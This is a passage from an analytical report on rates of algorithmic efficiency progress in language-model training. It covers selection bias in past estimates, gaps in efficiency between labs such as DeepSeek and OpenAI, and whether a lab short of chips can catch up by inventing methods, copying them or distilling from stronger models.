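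All these estimates use compute figures that labs chose after seeing how well their methods worked. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that this can distort the estimated rate when all labs are assumed to be equally efficient at any one date, as they were in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. If a lab with better methods also uses more data, some of the benefit of the methods is attributed to the data, and progress looks too slow. If better methods let a lab use less data, progress looks too fast. In his simulations, a true rate of 45% a year came out as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

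Whitfill also compared the 2024 paper's figure for the returns to data, 0.04, with the 0.37 from controlled experiments. A first-pass correction would make progress about nine times slower, reducing the paper's rate from 0.99 a year on a logarithmic scale to 0.11, or 1.1-fold a year. Whitfill warns that the two figures could differ for many other reasons. Ho, in Epoch AI's essay on software progress, called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

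In the same essay, from February 2026, Ho collected estimates of yearly improvement ranging from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. His own estimate was about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. He added that this number might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Basis | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 231 models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
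| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | $k$ from 12 Llama models, most capable models | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues, highest $b$ | $k$ from 12 Llama models, most efficient models | 9 | 3–40 |
| Ho and colleagues, Llama 3.1 only | $k$ from 4 models | 20 | 7–50 |
| Ho and colleagues, line method | Median over capability levels | 10 | 2–400 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families | 3.5 | |
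| Scher, median | Line method, models from 2023–2025 | 16 | 2–30,000 |
| Scher, weighted mean | Same lines | 57 | 2–30,000 |
| Scher, own view | Judgement | 20 | 2–200 |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | Judgement, all training compute | 10 | 2–50 |

Some of the ranges are 95% confidence intervals, those for the two judgements are 80% intervals, and those for the line method show the spread between capability levels.

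### What the rate measures

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Mertens and colleagues found that improvements shared by the whole industry made training 7.5 times more efficient over the period of their sample. In the same data, the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. The second number is much larger because it tracks the model that reached each level with the least compute. That model benefits from shared improvements, its developer's own techniques and whatever made that run turn out well. With many developers trying, the least compute used to reach a given level falls faster than the compute a typical model uses to reach it.

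The line method measures this kind of catch-up progress. The formula method, when applied to the most capable models, comes closer to measuring frontier progress. Policy papers sometimes merge the two. For example, *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a single range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year, based partly on Ho's and Scher's work. The *International AI Safety Report* gives 2-fold to 6-fold, close to the formula-based estimates and well below Scher's.

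Training efficiency may also improve at different rates for different skills. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, gathered scores on six benchmarks for about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026. For each benchmark they estimated how high a model near the top of the field could score with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of the six, curves fitted to earlier models still described later ones, with an error below 2%. In mathematical reasoning, the score attainable with a given amount of compute kept rising. A rate averaged over ten benchmarks could therefore badly mislead an analyst interested in a particular skill.

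The falling price of using AI is a poor measure of how fast training efficiency improves. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, but much of that drop comes from cheaper hardware, changes in pricing and extra training that makes a model cheaper to run. For openly released models, better algorithms account for about a 3-fold drop a year.

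### Where the gains come from

A rate of 10-fold a year is hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later and has a broadly similar design. At 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient. He thinks better data and scale-dependent innovation explain much of the difference.

The evidence for scale-dependent innovation comes mainly from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* implies for 2012 to 2023. They first took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and swapped its components one at a time for alternatives. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The separate gains, including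 the one from replacing the older LSTM design with the Transformer, multiplied to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested innovations, the total at small scale stayed under 100-fold.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easier level of performance to 29-fold at a harder one. Their fitted curves show by how much. The loss, a measure of prediction error, falls towards a floor of 1.9, and the part above the floor shrinks in proportion to $F^{-0.093}$ for the modern Transformer and $F^{-0.067}$ for the LSTM, where $F$ is training compute. To match a Transformer trained with $F$, an LSTM needs compute in proportion to $F^{0.093/0.067}$, so the gain from switching is

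$$\text{gain}(F) \propto F^{\,0.093/0.067 - 1} \approx F^{\,0.39}$$

A lab with a hundredth of the compute therefore gets a gain about six times smaller from the same innovation.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the compute of notable models in 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to early Transformers raised efficiency 352-fold, dividing compute better between model size and training data raised it 3.7-fold, and all other changes raised it 2.6-fold. Together these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, while the gain the researchers set out to explain was 22,000-fold, or 2.8-fold a year. The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the 3,360-fold total in logarithmic terms.

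These figures involve a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the curves extend about five powers of ten past them. A 25% change in the difference between the two exponents moves the total from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and the range is far wider if the curves are not held fixed at a compute level that the experiments covered. The paper's main claim still holds under these changes, because most of the gain comes from innovations that work better at scale. Sanderson and colleagues (2025), whose results the paper cites, also found this pattern in small experiments. They got only about 1.7-fold from specific components such as a better way of encoding word order, but estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain from the move to Transformers at around $10^{19}$ FLOP.

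Beren Millidge first made the case for data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He argues that what forecasters call algorithmic progress is mostly the gains that compute does not explain, and that most of those gains come from better training data. Developers have moved from raw web text to heavily filtered and partly synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they pay a great deal for it. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than a billion dollars in revenue. Ho finds the argument strongest on distillation, because a small model called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Millidge also concedes that algorithms seem to have contributed more in 2025 than in 2022 to 2024, through new training methods such as reinforcement learning and new designs from DeepSeek and Google.

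In *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 and its web pages to the open model OLMo-2 and the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained the combinations with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and better recipes 3.7-fold. Changing both together improved it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is much less than the product of the separate gains.

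That is also well below the 3-fold historical rate. Patel and Han attribute this partly to the small scale of their runs and to benchmarks on which only some kinds of data improve scores. They did not test synthetic data or post-training, which matter a lot for recent models. Their result supports Millidge's view for small-scale pre-training but does not show what happens in the largest runs.

Scale-dependence can't be the whole explanation either. Ho notes that capabilities rose in the year before his essay although training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependence.

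### Why the rate may not apply to a lab with few chips

Published rates of efficiency improvement describe labs whose training compute was growing several-fold a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates the rate without that growth, using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach experiments. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency relative to an LSTM improved 21,400-fold for labs that kept up with the growth in compute, doubling about every 7 months. For a lab that stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP, it improved 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers, which every serious lab has already made.

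The past rate also depends on the older design it is measured against. Gundlach and colleagues consider a hypothetical series of ever larger Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each word. The series gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about 2-fold. An analyst who applies the 63% rate to a lab that already trains Transformers would count improvements the lab made years ago as new.

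In an extreme case, a smaller lab gains nothing from new methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with the formula $C = \min(A, T) \times T$, where $A$ is the state of algorithms and $T$ is training compute. If $A$ rises from 100 to 400, a lab with $T = 400$ becomes four times as capable, while a lab with $T = 100$ does not improve. Real innovations are less extreme, but some also help larger labs more. Forethought cites two studies that found that the advantage of a mixture of experts over an ordinary Transformer grows with compute. The studies disagree about its size, with one estimating 20-fold at $10^{20}$ FLOP and the other 7-fold at $10^{22}$. Reinforcement learning may also work poorly below a certain scale, though Forethought says the evidence is inconclusive.

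A shortage of chips can also slow a lab's own research. Whitfill and colleagues model efficiency gains as coming from experiments, so the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. The model assumes that compute limits research more than the number of researchers does, which is disputed. It also covers only a lab's own discoveries, and a lab that copies published methods can improve faster than its own experiments would allow.

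Better data may favour the small lab. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for poor material. In their view, a very large model can learn from almost anything and does worse if filtering leaves it with too little text. Forethought cites a study that also found the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows. Distillation also favours a lab that is behind.

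An analyst therefore can't assume either that a lab with few chips improves more slowly than the leaders or that it improves at the same rate. The experiments used at most about $10^{19}$ FLOP, while even a small competitor trains its best models with $10^{24}$ or more. Nobody has published a comparable test between $10^{24}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP, the range that now separates restricted labs from leading ones. For now, a forecast for a restricted lab should at least include the slower rates of 1.5- to 2-fold a year.

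### Choosing a rate

A catch-up rate converts into a waiting time. If a rival can spend $1/n$ of the compute behind an existing model and the requirement falls by a factor $g$ each year, the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\ln n}{\ln g}$$

The time until the same capability can be reached with a hundredth of the compute is 4.2 years if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, 2 years at 10-fold, 18 months at 20-fold and about 14 months at 60-fold. A central rate of 10- to 20-fold a year is reasonable for recent models, since the 3-fold estimate covers only the period up to 2023 and the 60-fold estimate depends too much on one threshold. But Ho's interval alone, from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, gives a range of 14 months to more than six years.

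An efficiency gain of 3- to 6-fold a year is a better starting point for frontier progress. Estimates by Ho and colleagues imply that the best models would gain about 0.3 units of capability a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) if compute stopped growing, compared with 0.55 if it kept growing. The gain without compute growth would be lower if innovation depends on scale. For a lab with fixed compute that cannot learn from stronger models, the small-scale experiments suggest a rate of 2-fold a year or less.

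The yearly rate belongs in the formula only when the two sides of the comparison have different dates. If the reference is a model from early 2025, every improvement the rival has made since then raises the factor $r$. If the reference is the other lab's newest model, that lab has improved too, and $r$ changes only if one of them is improving faster. Multiplying by the full yearly rate would then count progress that both labs have made as an advantage for the rival.

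## How much efficiency differs between labs at the same date

Labs that release models in the same month still differ in how much capability they get from each FLOP. This difference is the factor $r$ with shared progress taken out. An analyst can measure it by comparing two models with similar scores, or by fitting a line to hundreds of models and checking how far each lab's models lie from it. For DeepSeek, the best-known case, the two methods conflict. In one comparison of two models, DeepSeek is about 4.6 times as efficient as OpenAI, but according to a fitted line, OpenAI is about 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek.

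### Comparing two models

For a pair of models, $r$ follows from their compute, their scores and their release dates:

$$r = \frac{F_{\text{ref}}}{F_{\text{rival}}} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{C_{\text{rival}} - C_{\text{ref}}}{k}\right) \times g^{-\Delta t}$$

$F$ is training compute, $C$ is capability, and the rival's model came out $\Delta t$ years after the reference lab's. The exponential term corrects for unequal scores, using the constant $k$ that Ho and colleagues took from the Llama models. On their figures, it divides $r$ by about 1.3 for each month of frontier progress that the rival's model is behind. The last term removes the efficiency gain an ordinary lab would have made between the two releases if efficiency improves $g$-fold a year.

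Take o1 and R1. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months later. If the two models are equally capable, and efficiency improves 10-fold a year, then

$$r \approx \frac{4 \times 10^{25}}{4 \times 10^{24}} \times 10^{-4/12} \approx \frac{10}{2.2} \approx 4.6$$

Four months of shared progress account for a factor of about 2, which leaves a factor of 4 to 5 for DeepSeek's own advantage. That remainder would be 7.9 if shared progress were 2-fold a year, and 2.7 if it were 50-fold. It also depends on which dates are compared. OpenAI released the full version of o1 only in December, and counting from then leaves 7.5. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. If it finished three months before the announcement, the remainder would be 2.6.

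The least certain number is o1's training compute. Epoch AI calls its figure a "speculative guesstimate". It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for later training. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o is 1 to $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which gives an $r$ between 1.2 and 5.8. If OpenAI used a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, $r$ would be higher still. So DeepSeek's advantage in this comparison could be large or almost zero.

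The scores are uncertain too. DeepSeek published results for R1 and o1 on 11 benchmarks, and o1 led on six. Labs tend to publish the benchmarks that suit their own models, so Epoch AI expected o1 to be somewhat better overall in *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. If R1 was two months of progress behind o1, the estimate of 4.6 falls to 2.7.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, compared Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek's R1. Meta used 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours. DeepSeek used 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, about one-eleventh as many, and got a model that performed as well or better. Sanderson and colleagues don't credit the gap to any one method, because the chips differ and DeepSeek changed many techniques at once.

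| Earlier model | Later model | Time apart | Compute ratio | Left after 10-fold yearly progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months | 10 | 4.6 |
| Meta Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | 5 months | 11 (in chip-hours) | 4.2 |
| xAI Grok 3 | Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 week | about 10 | about 10 |
| xAI Grok 4 | OpenAI GPT-5 | 1 month | 5 | 4.1 |

The largest and smallest remaining differences in efficiency are each between two American companies. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the training compute. Over a year, that rate of improvement would be $5^{12}$, or about 240 million-fold. Epoch AI doubts that this reflects real progress, and thinks both Grok models were probably inefficient for their size.

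Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a less certain case. Its compute estimate is low-confidence, and it passes the 45 that Grok 3 had reached first on the Artificial Analysis index only when it reasons at length before answering. It scores about 50 with that reasoning and 41 without it, so some of its apparent training efficiency comes from inference-time compute. All four pairs date from 2024 and 2025, so they don't show how efficient xAI or DeepSeek is now.

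People noticed these pairs because the gaps were surprising, so the pairs overstate the usual difference between labs. A single pair also can't show whether one lab is more efficient in general or only made one unusually efficient model. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread within single companies between the 10th and 90th percentiles of efficiency. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, one standard deviation is a factor of about 4.3. For the gap between two models from equally efficient labs, the standard deviation is a factor of about 7.8, and nearly half of such pairs would show a gap larger than 4.6-fold.

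Flagship models probably vary less in efficiency, because labs test a recipe carefully before a very large run. But with the full spread across models, an analyst would need about nine models from each of two labs to estimate the difference in efficiency between the labs to within a factor of 2.

The ratio of two models' training compute also doesn't measure efficiency when the models differ in capability. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts GPT-4.5 at $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and DeepSeek-V3 at $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, and attributes the 115-fold difference to DeepSeek's architecture. But GPT-4.5 had the highest score of any model Mertens and colleagues studied. Much of its extra compute went into greater capability, so 115 is far too high an estimate of $r$.

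### Distance from a fitted line

The fit by Mertens and colleagues avoids the problem of single pairs because it uses all their models at once. The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. The developer's part of the fit, $\nu$, is the amount by which a lab's models beat the line on average, in log-odds. Dividing by the slope $\beta$, which is 0.789 per tenfold compute, turns it into a compute factor:

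$$M = 10^{\,\nu/\beta}$$

DeepSeek's $\nu$ is 0.282, so $M$ is $10^{0.282/0.789}$, or about 2.3. A typical small developer would need about 2.3 times DeepSeek's compute to reach the same score. The ranges below cover one standard error in $\nu$.

| Developer | Compute factor relative to small developers | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62 | 50–76 |
| Microsoft | 61 | 47–78 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 14–36 |
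| xAI | 13 | 1.5–118 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 1.4–79 |
| Anthropic | 8.7 | 1.3–60 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7.0 | 3.9–12 |
| Google | 6.2 | 3.5–11 |
| Meta | 4.8 | 2.1–11 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 1.2–4.4 |

DeepSeek ranks last of the ten labs despite its reputation for efficiency. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the labs analysts most often use as a reference, have ranges so wide that the data hardly constrain them. These three labs release few models and disclose little about them, but Mertens and colleagues included the labs because their models are well known. Microsoft may rank high partly because of its small Phi models, a well-known example of training on synthetic text.

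The ranking also changes with the sample. In the full sample, Meta looks about twice as efficient as DeepSeek. Among the 122 models from the ten major developers, the two are equal. Among the half of those models with the most compute, DeepSeek looks 7.4 times as efficient as Meta, which fits the comparison of V3 and Llama 3.1 405B much better. An analyst studying frontier models should use the fit to large models, although it rests on only 61 of them. In that fit, OpenAI still looks 4.2 times as efficient as DeepSeek.

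The slope $\beta$ matters as much as the lab's own effect, because it divides the exponent. OpenAI's factor is 10 with a slope of 0.789, but would be 22 if the slope were one standard error lower and 6.6 if it were one standard error higher.

The training compute figures for the closed models are guesses. Mertens and colleagues took figures for 16 models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes its own estimates, and warn that these are very uncertain. The figure for GPT-4.5 is about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, ten times the figure in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*. It is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of the size of the training cluster. At 33% utilisation, a run of $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP would have needed about 850,000 H100s for 165 days, but Epoch AI's high estimate is 100,000.

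If the compute figure is ten times too high, the efficiency estimate for GPT-4.5 is ten times too low. Correcting it would raise OpenAI's estimated efficiency relative to DeepSeek's and widen the conflict with the o1 pair. It would also affect the finding that scale alone explains the whole gain at the frontier. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the log-odds rose by 2.5. The fit attributes a gain of 2.9 to scale and subtracts 1.3 for GPT-4.5's inefficiency. With a tenth of the compute, those figures would shrink to about 2.1 and 0.5. Scale would still account for most of the gain, and the pattern also held when Mertens and colleagues left out all the LifeArchitect.ai figures.

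A fitted line is also less reliable if labs choose their compute after seeing how good their methods are. Whitfill argues that the yearly rate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* might be about nine times too high for this reason, because the paper assumed equal software quality at every lab. The ninefold figure depends on the paper's low estimate of the returns to data, which the paper had attributed to the size of the models in its sample.

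The objection matters for comparing labs because shared progress and differences between labs together have to explain the observed gap. If efficiency improves only 1.1-fold a year, shared progress over the four months between o1 and R1 explains a factor of only 1.03. Nearly all of the tenfold gap would then come from DeepSeek's advantage or from an error in the figure for o1. An analyst who lowers the yearly rate without raising the difference between labs leaves part of the gap unexplained.

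Mertens and colleagues largely avoid assuming that labs are equal, since their fit gives each major developer its own level. The fit cannot correct for choices that vary from model to model, so a lab that tries several recipes in small runs and gives the most compute to the best one will still distort the slope. Whitfill suggests using experiments that assign compute at random, or an outside event that changes a lab's compute without changing its methods. Export controls look like such an event, but they may also push labs to change their methods.

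### What DeepSeek's published cost left out

DeepSeek disclosed unusually full details about V3's training. It used 2,048 H800 chips, which took 3.7 days to process each trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). The training text had 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took 55 days and 2.7 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million at $2 per chip-hour.

The model's size gives a separate check. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token:

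$$6 \times 37 \times 10^{9} \times 14.8 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

This implies the chips ran at about 23% of their 8-bit peak, which is ordinary for H800s. Epoch AI found no sign that DeepSeek had understated its costs and thought they were, if anything, high for a model of this design.

Epoch AI then estimated the compute used in the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. The main phase had about 8,000 steps. Epoch AI assumed that each step used 1,024 questions with 64 attempts per question, as in DeepSeek's earlier work, and that the average attempt was 4,000 tokens long. That makes 2.1 trillion tokens, or about $6.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP at 8 FLOP per active parameter per token. Epoch AI put the total cost of going from V3 to R1 at around 1 million dollars.

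That estimate was probably too high. *DeepSeek R1*, a technical summary of the model, lists 101,000 H800-hours for the main phase, 5,000 for creating data and 41,000 for the final version, costing 294,000 dollars in total. Even at full 8-bit speed, H800s could perform only $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in 101,000 hours, less than Epoch AI's estimate for the main phase. At 23% utilisation, all 147,000 hours come to about $1.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which would put R1's total nearer $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ than $4 \times 10^{24}$. The revision barely changes the comparison with o1, because most of R1's compute went into V3.

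The 294,000 dollar figure excludes the base model, and the 5.3 million dollar figure excludes experiments, failed runs, staff and overheads. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 10% to 23% of research spending at three other companies. If DeepSeek was similar, the research behind V3 and R1 used roughly 25 to 60 million dollars of compute. These omissions do not affect $r$, because $r$ compares the FLOP of final runs on both sides.

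Many people doubted the V3 figures because the model was so good for its compute. Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute and scored clearly worse, which Epoch AI attributed to architectural improvements that Llama 3 lacked. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* also rated V3 extremely good per FLOP compared with its peers. Even so, Epoch AI's best guess in January 2025 was that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in software efficiency. If software efficiency improves 10-fold a year, a lab six months behind has an $r$ of about 0.3.

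DeepSeek's $r$ relative to OpenAI is therefore 0.2 on the fitted line, 0.3 by Epoch AI's judgement of V3, and between 1.2 and 5.8 from the o1 pair, depending on the guess for GPT-4o. The low values deserve more weight for early 2025 because the high ones depend on a figure for o1 that nobody outside OpenAI can check. But the fitted line also uses guessed compute for OpenAI, and $r$ could still be slightly above 1.

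### Whether a shortage of chips makes labs efficient

DeepSeek's success popularized the idea that a lab with few chips learns to use them better. This is plausible because a lab without the chips for a larger training run has more to gain from a more efficient one. Epoch AI notes that such a lab can also take more risks, because a failed experiment with a new design wastes less compute at a small scale.

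DeepSeek's work on communication between chips when training V3 mostly made up for the slower links on its H800s. Each layer of the network sends a token to 8 of 256 specialised sub-networks, called experts, most of which sit on different chips. Epoch AI calculated that sending the data to the experts over the ordinary network between servers would alone take 11 days. The rest of the traffic would multiply that several times, to longer than the whole run. DeepSeek overlapped communication with arithmetic and arranged for nearby experts to work on the same tokens, so that more of the data went over the faster links between neighbouring chips. On H800s, those links run at less than half the speed of an H100's. With these changes, the chips reached 23% of their peak speed.

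If a shortage of chips made labs more efficient, labs that train smaller models should get more from each FLOP. Mertens and colleagues found that developers whose models were ten times larger had a compute factor 6.6 points lower, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no relationship. The two most efficient developers in their data, Nvidia and Microsoft, have no shortage of chips.

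There is also a selection effect, because many labs have few chips and outsiders hear mostly about the ones that produced a surprising model. Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", which describes scarcity as a hindrance rather than an advantage.

In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI looked at three ways a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could catch up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of their models. Each closes the gap only if it helps the smaller lab more than the larger one.

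#### Inventing better methods

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers the best evidence that small labs can innovate. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in its Llama models up to Llama 3 or that DeepSeek used up to V3. For each one, he added up the FLOP used to train every model in the experiments of the paper that introduced it. The original Transformer experiments took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100s, a chip from 2016.

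Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP to develop, because most such methods do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be tested without a full training run. Some still needed many chips. ZeRO, a way of splitting a model's training across machines, took hardware equal to about 50 H100s to develop. Barnett calculated that about half the innovations would have been possible with either no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 or no more than eight H100s. He concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

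His totals cover the experiments in the successful papers but, as he acknowledges, leave out the ideas that failed and the later tests of whether a method works at scale. Those tests are necessary and take a lot of compute. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, said that many innovations ["look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale"]. A lab with few chips can find promising methods using little compute, but it struggles to learn which will work in its largest run.

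Algorithmic innovations are also getting more expensive to discover. In Barnett's data, the FLOP used to develop each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware about 2.1-fold, while compute per dollar grew only 1.3-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and $10^{24}$ FLOP. DeepSeek had more chips than that for V3, but $10^{24}$ FLOP is almost a third of what V3's training run took. A lab of that size would have enough compute for a few such innovations, but not for dozens.

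Larger labs have other advantages. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Some innovations also work better at large scale. Epoch AI therefore expects that new methods, if they favour either side, will favour the labs with more compute.

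#### Copying the leaders' methods

Copying clearly works, and DeepSeek relied on it heavily for V3. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett counted for the model. He thinks even that share is too high, since companies tend to cite their own work.

Copying can also be fast. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team that knew only the outline of the design released a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. It probably used about half the training compute, but it scored 80% where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Epoch AI has also heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the o1 announcement.

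Even a lab that learned a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would advance during that time. Ideas and researchers also move in both directions. DeepSeek, for example, published the details of V3, so any American lab could adopt them. MiniMax and Zhipu still used most of their research compute for experiments, which they would have little reason to do if they could simply copy what works. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

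#### Training on the leaders' outputs

Distillation is the one route that Epoch AI thinks clearly favours the smaller lab, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Estimates of a distilled model's training compute usually count only the student's own run and leave out the compute that produced the teacher.

Suppose a lab uses distillation to train a student model with $10^{24}$ FLOP, and the student matches a teacher that took $10^{25}$. The lab appears ten times as efficient as the teacher's developer. If matching the teacher without distillation would have taken $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, distillation contributed a factor of 3 and the lab's own methods contributed about 3.3. Both factors help the lab match an existing model, but only its own methods help it build one better than any teacher.

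Counting the compute used to generate the teacher's answers would barely change the total. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. At 4 FLOP per active parameter per token, R1 needed about $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP to write them, less than a thousandth of the compute in V3's training run. Larger campaigns also use relatively little compute. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, which would be about 130 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each.

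Distillation saves more compute on some tests than on others. Epoch AI studied the models that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. To reach the same score, the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and orders of magnitude less on MATH (competition math problems). The distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on MATH, compared with 97.3% for R1, but only 49.1% on GPQA, compared with 71.5% for R1.

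The evidence on distillation is thinner for a broad set of abilities. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation gives a several-fold saving, short of the tenfold a compute-poor lab would need. It also thinks such a lab would still have to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to match the leaders' reasoning across many kinds of task.

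This saving lasts only as long as the lab can use a strong teacher. If leading companies reserve their best models for their own staff or selected customers, a rival's measured $r$ will overstate what it can do next. Leading labs also distil from their own larger models. Epoch AI's essay on software progress suggests that OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, in which case o3's training compute understates the compute OpenAI needed to build it.

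### Where the numbers come from

Reliable figures for training compute exist mainly for open models. Mertens and colleagues could find the amount of training text for only 291 models. They covered most of the rest by tracing modified versions back to 211 base models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta are among the labs that publish such details, so analysts can compare those three fairly well. Governments usually want a comparison with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish much less about their leading models.

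Estimates for a closed model vary widely even when outsiders have good evidence. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5's cluster and running time differ by a factor of 4.6, as much as DeepSeek's whole estimated advantage in the o1 pair.

Benchmarks cause a separate error because labs can train for them. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on the hardest MATH problems, the gap between efficient and inefficient models of the same lab rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suspect that some developers trained specifically for mathematics. An analyst who measured $r$ on that test would greatly overestimate those labs' efficiency at most other tasks.

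According to Epoch AI, distilled models are especially prone to this, and OpenAI's small "mini" models are often worse at recalling facts than their general scores suggest. A better procedure is to calculate $r$ separately on several benchmarks, including some that appeared after the lab finished training, and to treat the spread as part of the uncertainty.

DeepSeek published the details of its training run, so an American analyst comparing it with OpenAI knows DeepSeek's training compute better than OpenAI's. Most of the uncertainty in $r$ comes from the American model. A government with the power to ask its own companies for their training compute could therefore narrow its estimate of a foreign lab's efficiency without learning anything new about that lab.

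## Correcting for reinforcement learning and inference-time compute

Knowing a lab's exact pre-training compute is no longer enough to tell how capable its best model is. Until late 2024, most language models took about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training, the stage that turns the raw model into a useful one, so analysts could ignore post-training. Then developers found ways to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, and a little extra training raised test scores a lot. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, the largest training runs grew about 5-fold a year, yet most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more but did not clearly beat its rivals.

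### What reasoning was worth in compute

Epoch AI expressed the gain from reasoning as a compute-equivalent gain. It fitted an S-shaped curve $S$ to the pre-training compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divided by the compute of the model it was probably built on:

$$G = \frac{S^{-1}(\text{score of reasoning model})}{F_{\text{base}}}$$

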